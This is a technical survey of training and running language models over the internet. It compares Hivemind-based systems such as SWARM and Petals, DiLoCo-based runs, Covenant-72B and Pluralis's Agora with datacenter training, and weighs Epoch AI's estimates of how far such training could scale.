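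Without the correction, asynchronous training had trouble converging when Zuo and colleagues halved the warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises gradually. The corrected version remained stable, and it also did better when they delayed one peer in each stage by half a second or a second. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that, on 24 L4s, uncorrected asynchronous SWARM was unstable even at a quarter of the normal learning rate, while the corrected version reached a lower loss than ordinary SWARM.

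Both SWARM tests used only the WikiText collection, which may make the method look better than it is. The most accurate version of the correction needs old copies of the weights, which SWARM can't use because its routes change. In tests on a single machine, the version without old copies did slightly better than GPipe on WikiText, with a perplexity of 29.90 against 30.63, but much worse on OpenWebText, at 108.20 against 65.17. *AsyncMesh* (Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2026) has since made the averaging between copies of a stage asynchronous as well, which removes another wait but adds another source of stale updates.

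### Petals: running a finished model

Petals, also built with Hivemind, lets people use the 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM on GPUs connected over the internet. BLOOM is far larger than any model in the DeDLOC or SWARM experiments, but the BigScience research project had already trained it and released its weights, so its size doesn't show how large a model Hivemind can train.

Each Petals server holds several consecutive layers. A user's computer, the client, finds a chain of servers that together hold the whole model and sends its data through them. When users fine-tune the model, the servers also pass gradients back to the client, which adjusts a small set of extra parameters. The servers never update their own weights, so Petals avoids the exchange of weight gradients that limits the training systems. In one test with a 176-billion-parameter model, the client trained roughly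 260,000 parameters, made up of 16 artificial input tokens of 14,336 numbers each and a small classifier.

*PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) reports BLOOM's speed on 14 GPUs in homes and university labs across Europe and North America, with connections of 100 to 1,000 Mb/s. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) adds a comparison with three A100s in one server. In the table, one generation step produces one token, a batched forward pass processes 64 sequences of 128 tokens, and all rows use 8-bit weights.

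| Hardware | Generation steps per second | Tokens per second in batched forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 real servers on two continents | 0.83 | 179.4 |
| Three A100 servers, 1 Gb/s, under 5 ms | 1.71 | 253.6 |
| Three A100 servers, 100 Mb/s, 100 ms | 1.23 | 112.2 |
| Three A100s inside one server | 2.46 | 279.5 |
| Eight A100s inside one server | 3.95 | not given |
| One A100 with offloading, theoretical maximum | 0.18 | 170.3 |

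At 0.83 steps per second, a 100-token answer takes two minutes. This speed is about a fifth of the eight-A100 server's, but more than four times the best offloading speed. Bandwidth hardly affects generation, because the activations for one token are less than 30 KB. Latency matters much more, because each token must pass through the whole chain before the next one can start.

Petals has less of an advantage over offloading in batched work, including fine-tuning. The 14 servers were only 5% faster than the theoretical maximum for one A100 with offloading. Three A100s with offloading could in theory process 325.1 tokens per second, more than Petals processed on three A100s over a fast network.

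Fine-tuning also needs a backward pass, which is slower still. On three A100 servers with 1 Gb/s connections, a typical setup processed 272.6 tokens per second in the forward pass and 82.8 in the backward pass, or about 64 per second for both passes combined. At that rate, it would take six months to process a billion tokens, which is a small amount for training a language model from scratch.

The follow-up study found the same pattern with Llama 2 70B on three T4s. Over a fast network, Petals generated 2.29 tokens per second. With 100 Mb/s connections and a 100 ms round trip, it generated 1.57, still 11 times the 0.139 from offloading on one T4. When three people shared the three T4s through Petals at the same time, each could generate 2.02 tokens per second. For large batches, however, each got 124.2 tokens per second, less than the 139.9 each could have generated by offloading on one T4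 alone.

### What server failures cost Petals

While generating text, servers store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a server disappears, its stored results are lost. Petals clients therefore keep a copy of everything they sent to each server and can resend it to a replacement.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this recovery method in 2023 with a smaller version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one machine, simulating random failures. The table gives steps per second for 1,024 tokens.

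| Chance that a transfer fails | Petals | Restart after each failure | Recompute earlier tokens every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.01% | 10.7 | 11.8 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 7.76 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 2.17 | did not finish within an hour | 0.89 |

Even rare failures make restarting impractical. With four stages, 1,024 tokens require about 4,100 transfers, so if one in a thousand fails, the chance of finishing without a failure is under 2%. Petals lost 27% of its speed at that failure rate and 80% when one transfer in a hundred failed. When nothing failed, it was 31% slower than the restarting method, which the researchers attribute to less mature software.

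Petals servers move between parts of the model when others leave, much as SWARM peers do. Borzunov and colleagues simulated 206 servers of different speeds, with about 15 to 110 online at any time. Throughput mostly stayed within 10% to 15% of the theoretical best. When servers picked their layers at random and never moved, throughput was zero most of the time, because at least one layer had no server.

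## Comparison with datacenter training and estimates of future scale

The Hivemind experiments described so far trained at most about a billion separate weights. Later runs over the internet have reached 72 billion, but the largest did not use Hivemind. The FLOP totals for INTELLECT-1, Node0 and Covenant-72B are estimates from the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Machines | Link speed | Total FLOP | Hivemind? |
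|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 2021 | 17 million | – | 91 volunteer devices, 16 cloud GPUs | about 15 Mb/s used | – | Yes |
| SWARM | 2023 | 1.01 billion | – | 400 T4s | up to 398 Mb/s used | – | Yes |
| OpenDiLoCo | 2024 | 1.1 billion | – | 4 servers, 32 H100s | 127–935 Mb/s | – | Yes |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 servers, 112 H100s | 0.5–4 Gb/s | 6 × 10²² | No |
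| Node0 | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | over 1,700 GPUs in all | often under 100 Mb/s | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Yes, heavily modified |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 peers at once, usually with 8 B200s each | 110 Mb/s up, 500 Mb/s down (stated limits) | 4.8 × 10²³ | No |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at once, and 44 of the operator's | 213 Mb/s–7.7 Gb/s for contributors | 3.1 × 10²² | Not stated |

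OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 both come from the company Prime Intellect. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) used Hivemind to connect the servers and average their results. Later that year, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) used the company's own framework, PRIME. The company may have switched partly because Hivemind's averaging did not work with the PyTorch feature that divides a model among the GPUs in a server, so each GPU in OpenDiLoCo held a full copy. That is feasible for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, but a model with 10 billion typically needs about 160 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer state, twice the memory of an H100.

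Pluralis built Node0 on Hivemind. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calls the library "critical" to that work but lists several parts the team had to replace. Hivemind's averaging in small groups took too many rounds and often failed to form groups, because it was designed for more peers than a stage usually had. A single hash table also became a bottleneck, so the team gave each stage its own. Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis's next system, Agora, as closest to SWARM and list improvements since Node0, but they do not say whether it still contains Hivemind code.

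### Training alone and averaging later

OpenDiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 both use DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. All n peers start a round with the same weights θ. Each trains alone for H steps and ends with its own weights θᵢ. The peers then average their changes:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

A second optimizer applies Δ to the shared weights as if it were a gradient. With H = 500, peers exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism.

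Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann measured how much worse models learn with DiLoCo than with ordinary data parallelism. With eight peers and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 13.73, against 13.68 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing. The difference was larger with four peers and 1.1 billion parameters. Ordinary training reached 10.52, DiLoCo with H = 125 reached 10.76, and DiLoCo with H = 500 reached 11.14.

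They then trained the larger model on servers in Canada, Finland and two US states. The servers computed for 67.5 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for five, so exchanges took only 6.9% of the total time. But this test used H = 500, the setting with the worse result. With H = 125, the servers would compute for about 17 minutes between exchanges, and five-minute exchanges would take 23% of the total time.

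INTELLECT-1's servers averaged their updates every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers. They computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for one to seven minutes, depending on their locations. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer average synchronization time of 8.3 minutes for the full 14-server setup. INTELLECT-1's utilization was 83% across three continents and 96% within the United States.

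The run also did well on a stricter measure, the share of the GPUs' rated speed used for the model's own arithmetic. INTELLECT-1 reached 36% to 41%. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Meta had the harder task because its model of 405 billion parameters did not fit in one server. Each INTELLECT-1 server could hold the whole model, so the servers had to exchange only their weight changes. INTELLECT-1 also ran on datacenter servers with eight H100s each, and the group of servers rarely changed. Whenever a new one joined, all the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model.

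### Covenant-72B's compression

Covenant-72B used rounds of 30 steps and compressed the exchanged data much more heavily. Each peer sent only the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The peer kept whatever it left out and added it to the next round's changes.

Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, or 94.5% utilization, with peers limited to uploading at 110 Mb/s and downloading at 500 Mb/s. Communication would take much longer at those speeds. Each peer's update is about 2 GB after compression, which takes 143 seconds to upload. Each peer then downloads the updates of up to 19 others, which takes another ten minutes and would lower utilization to about 62%. The reported 70 seconds would be roughly right if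 the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast, or if they applied to each of a peer's eight GPUs.

In this design, each peer's download also grows as more peers join, because every peer downloads every other peer's update. With 200 peers, each would download about 390 GB per round. In an all-reduce, the traffic per peer stays nearly the same as peers join.

The utilization figure also leaves out rejected work. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, so a validator program tested whether updates lowered the loss and chose which ones to use. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them, so about 30% of submitted updates went unused. However, keeping some peers in reserve made it possible to replace departing ones quickly.

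Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a datacenter on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%. The comparison shows that a large model can learn well despite heavy compression, but not how much the compression hurt performance, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data.

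### Agora against a datacenter

The Agora run, which produced Pluralis-8B, is the most direct test against a datacenter, because Avraham and colleagues compared both speed and learning. They divided the model into seven stages. Sending the uncompressed activations for one 4,096-token sequence over a 200 Mb/s connection would take more than three seconds. Agora restricts the layers' outputs so that all 5,120 numbers per token can be reconstructed exactly from about 51, which cuts this traffic 100-fold. Peers in the same stage update their own copies of the weights and average 5% of them in the background every 20 steps, so a weight can go up to 400 steps without being averaged.

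The run lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and settled at about 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens per second for each TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) of rated GPU speed. The datacenter figure is 6.74, which makes Agora about 63% as efficient. On its dashboard, Pluralis attributes the datacenter figure to a published December 2024 benchmark in which eight H100s trained Llama 3 8B with TorchTitan, a PyTorch training program. Those GPUs reached 40% of their rated speed, similar to Meta's large cluster, so the benchmark is a reasonable substitute for a datacenter run of the same model.

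At the benchmark's efficiency, about 26 H100s would have matched the speed of Agora's roughly 100 GPUs. Some of the efficiency gap probably comes from recomputation rather than the network. Agora's peers compute every forward pass twice to save memory, which adds about a third to the arithmetic.

Pluralis's own machines supplied much of the computing power. Contributors could join only the five middle stages, while the company ran the first and last stages on 24 machines that provided 30% of the pool's rated speed. It also ran four machines in each middle stage, which would bring its share to about half if those machines were of average speed for their stages. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, because a contributor leaving partway through could have ruined a round of averaging for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized".

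The 63% also does not show how much the stages differed. The first and last stages ran at 36% to 39% of their GPUs' rated speed, but the middle stages ran at only 19% to 22%. The gap was partly deliberate, because Pluralis gave the middle stages spare capacity so that departures would not slow the run.

To test how well Pluralis-8B learned, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a reliable cluster of identical machines. The reference model's loss was slightly lower. It used the same compressed layers and partial averaging as Pluralis-8B, so the comparison measures only the harm from unreliable, unequal machines. The reference run also ended after 27,000 steps, while Pluralis-8B trained for 60,000 and finished with a loss of 2.41. In a separate test, billion-parameter models with compressed layers matched a central reference over about 10,000 steps, which suggests that this compression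 does little harm at small scale.

### Departures and failed averaging

Contributors joined the Agora run 669 times and left 607 times. With about 61 connected at once, each stayed three or four days on average. Throughput was mostly steady, apart from two temporary drops. When many contributors left together around step 40,000, the loss was briefly unstable but recovered within a few thousand steps.

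Datacenter hardware fails much less often. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. That is one every three hours for the whole cluster, or one per 2,100 GPU-days. Agora lost a contributor about every 3.5 machine-days, or 600 times as often per machine. However, each interruption is more disruptive in a datacenter because the whole run stops and restarts from a saved copy, while Agora continues with the remaining machines.

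Failed averaging threatens learning more than peer departures do. Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused failures while training a smaller model with 16 peers per stage. Learning slowed substantially when fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed each averaging round, and it recovered after the faulty peers were gone. In the main run, peers therefore shut themselves down if they failed two out of three rounds.

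### The gap to frontier models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

Epoch AI estimated that those runs used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Neither of the 2026 runs in the table exceeded that range, so they did not narrow the gap.

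Epoch AI expects that developers can overcome the limits of slow connections. Compared with INTELLECT-1, sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times as large with the same traffic. Larger models also need proportionally more training data, so training it would take 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data during computation could double the model size again, which would quadruple the computation. Together, these steps would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3 but not of frontier models at the end of 2025. Covenant-72B has since shown that even heavier compression can work, although apparently on faster connections than its paper states.

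Epoch AI also found that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. The 20-fold rate is uncertain, however, because Epoch AI reports 600,000-fold growth since 2020, which over five years is only 14-fold a year. More recent growth looks slower still. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and appeared 15 months later, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. Two runs by different companies are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate internet runs would not catch up with frontier models.

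### Finding enough computers

Epoch AI sees gathering enough computers as the real limit, and uses two earlier networks to estimate how many might be available. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the network stays at its peak and trains as efficiently as it simulated proteins. Folding@home's computers work on separate tasks and don't have to exchange gradients. Many would also fail Agora's entry requirements, which included 80 GB of RAM and a GPU with 24 GB of memory.

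The second comparison is Bitcoin, whose mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money could pay for a gigawatt AI datacenter, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train neural networks, so the comparison shows only how much people will invest in a network that pays them. Anyone able to raise $30 billion for AI hardware would also have good reason to put it in one place, where it would work more efficiently.

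From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer runs would raise the total increase in computing to 50- to 5,000-fold. It expects this to sustain the current growth for three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, such increases would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. There may also be less room to grow, because Folding@home's peak was less than three times the 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second that Epoch AI estimates for the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B. Both points strengthen Epoch AI's conclusion that training over the internet is unlikely to catch up this decade.

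More peers also make DiLoCo less efficient. Citing a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one peer to eight has the same effect as using 1.5 times less computing. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the penalty for n peers is

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ n),

or about 6 for 10,000 peers. At that penalty, the Folding@home-sized run would be worth only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of datacenter training.

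The figure of 6 is speculative because it extends a trend from eight peers to more than a thousand times as many. Developers could also reduce the penalty by having groups of computers share one copy of the model. With 10,000 computers in 100 groups, the same formula gives a penalty of about 2.5. For a similar reason, Agora's operators did not expand their last stage beyond 16 machines, even though it was the slowest. They expected more copies to drift apart and slow learning.

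Avraham and colleagues are more optimistic about larger models. They expect the square-cube law to reduce the bandwidth each contributor needs for a given amount of computing, and to make delays easier to hide. They calculate that averaging would take the same share of each contributor's time at any model size, because larger stages take longer both to compute and to average. But they acknowledge that newcomers would have to download more data, and that adding stages would mean more trips across the network. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its business depends on models that contributors train and own together.

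Their argument covers bandwidth and delay, but not where enough contributors would come from. Agora received 3.3 million requests to join, but they came from only 612 internet addresses, and most were repeated attempts while the run was full. If all 612 had trained together for 100 days at about the speed and efficiency of the middle stages, they would have performed roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Covenant-72B used.
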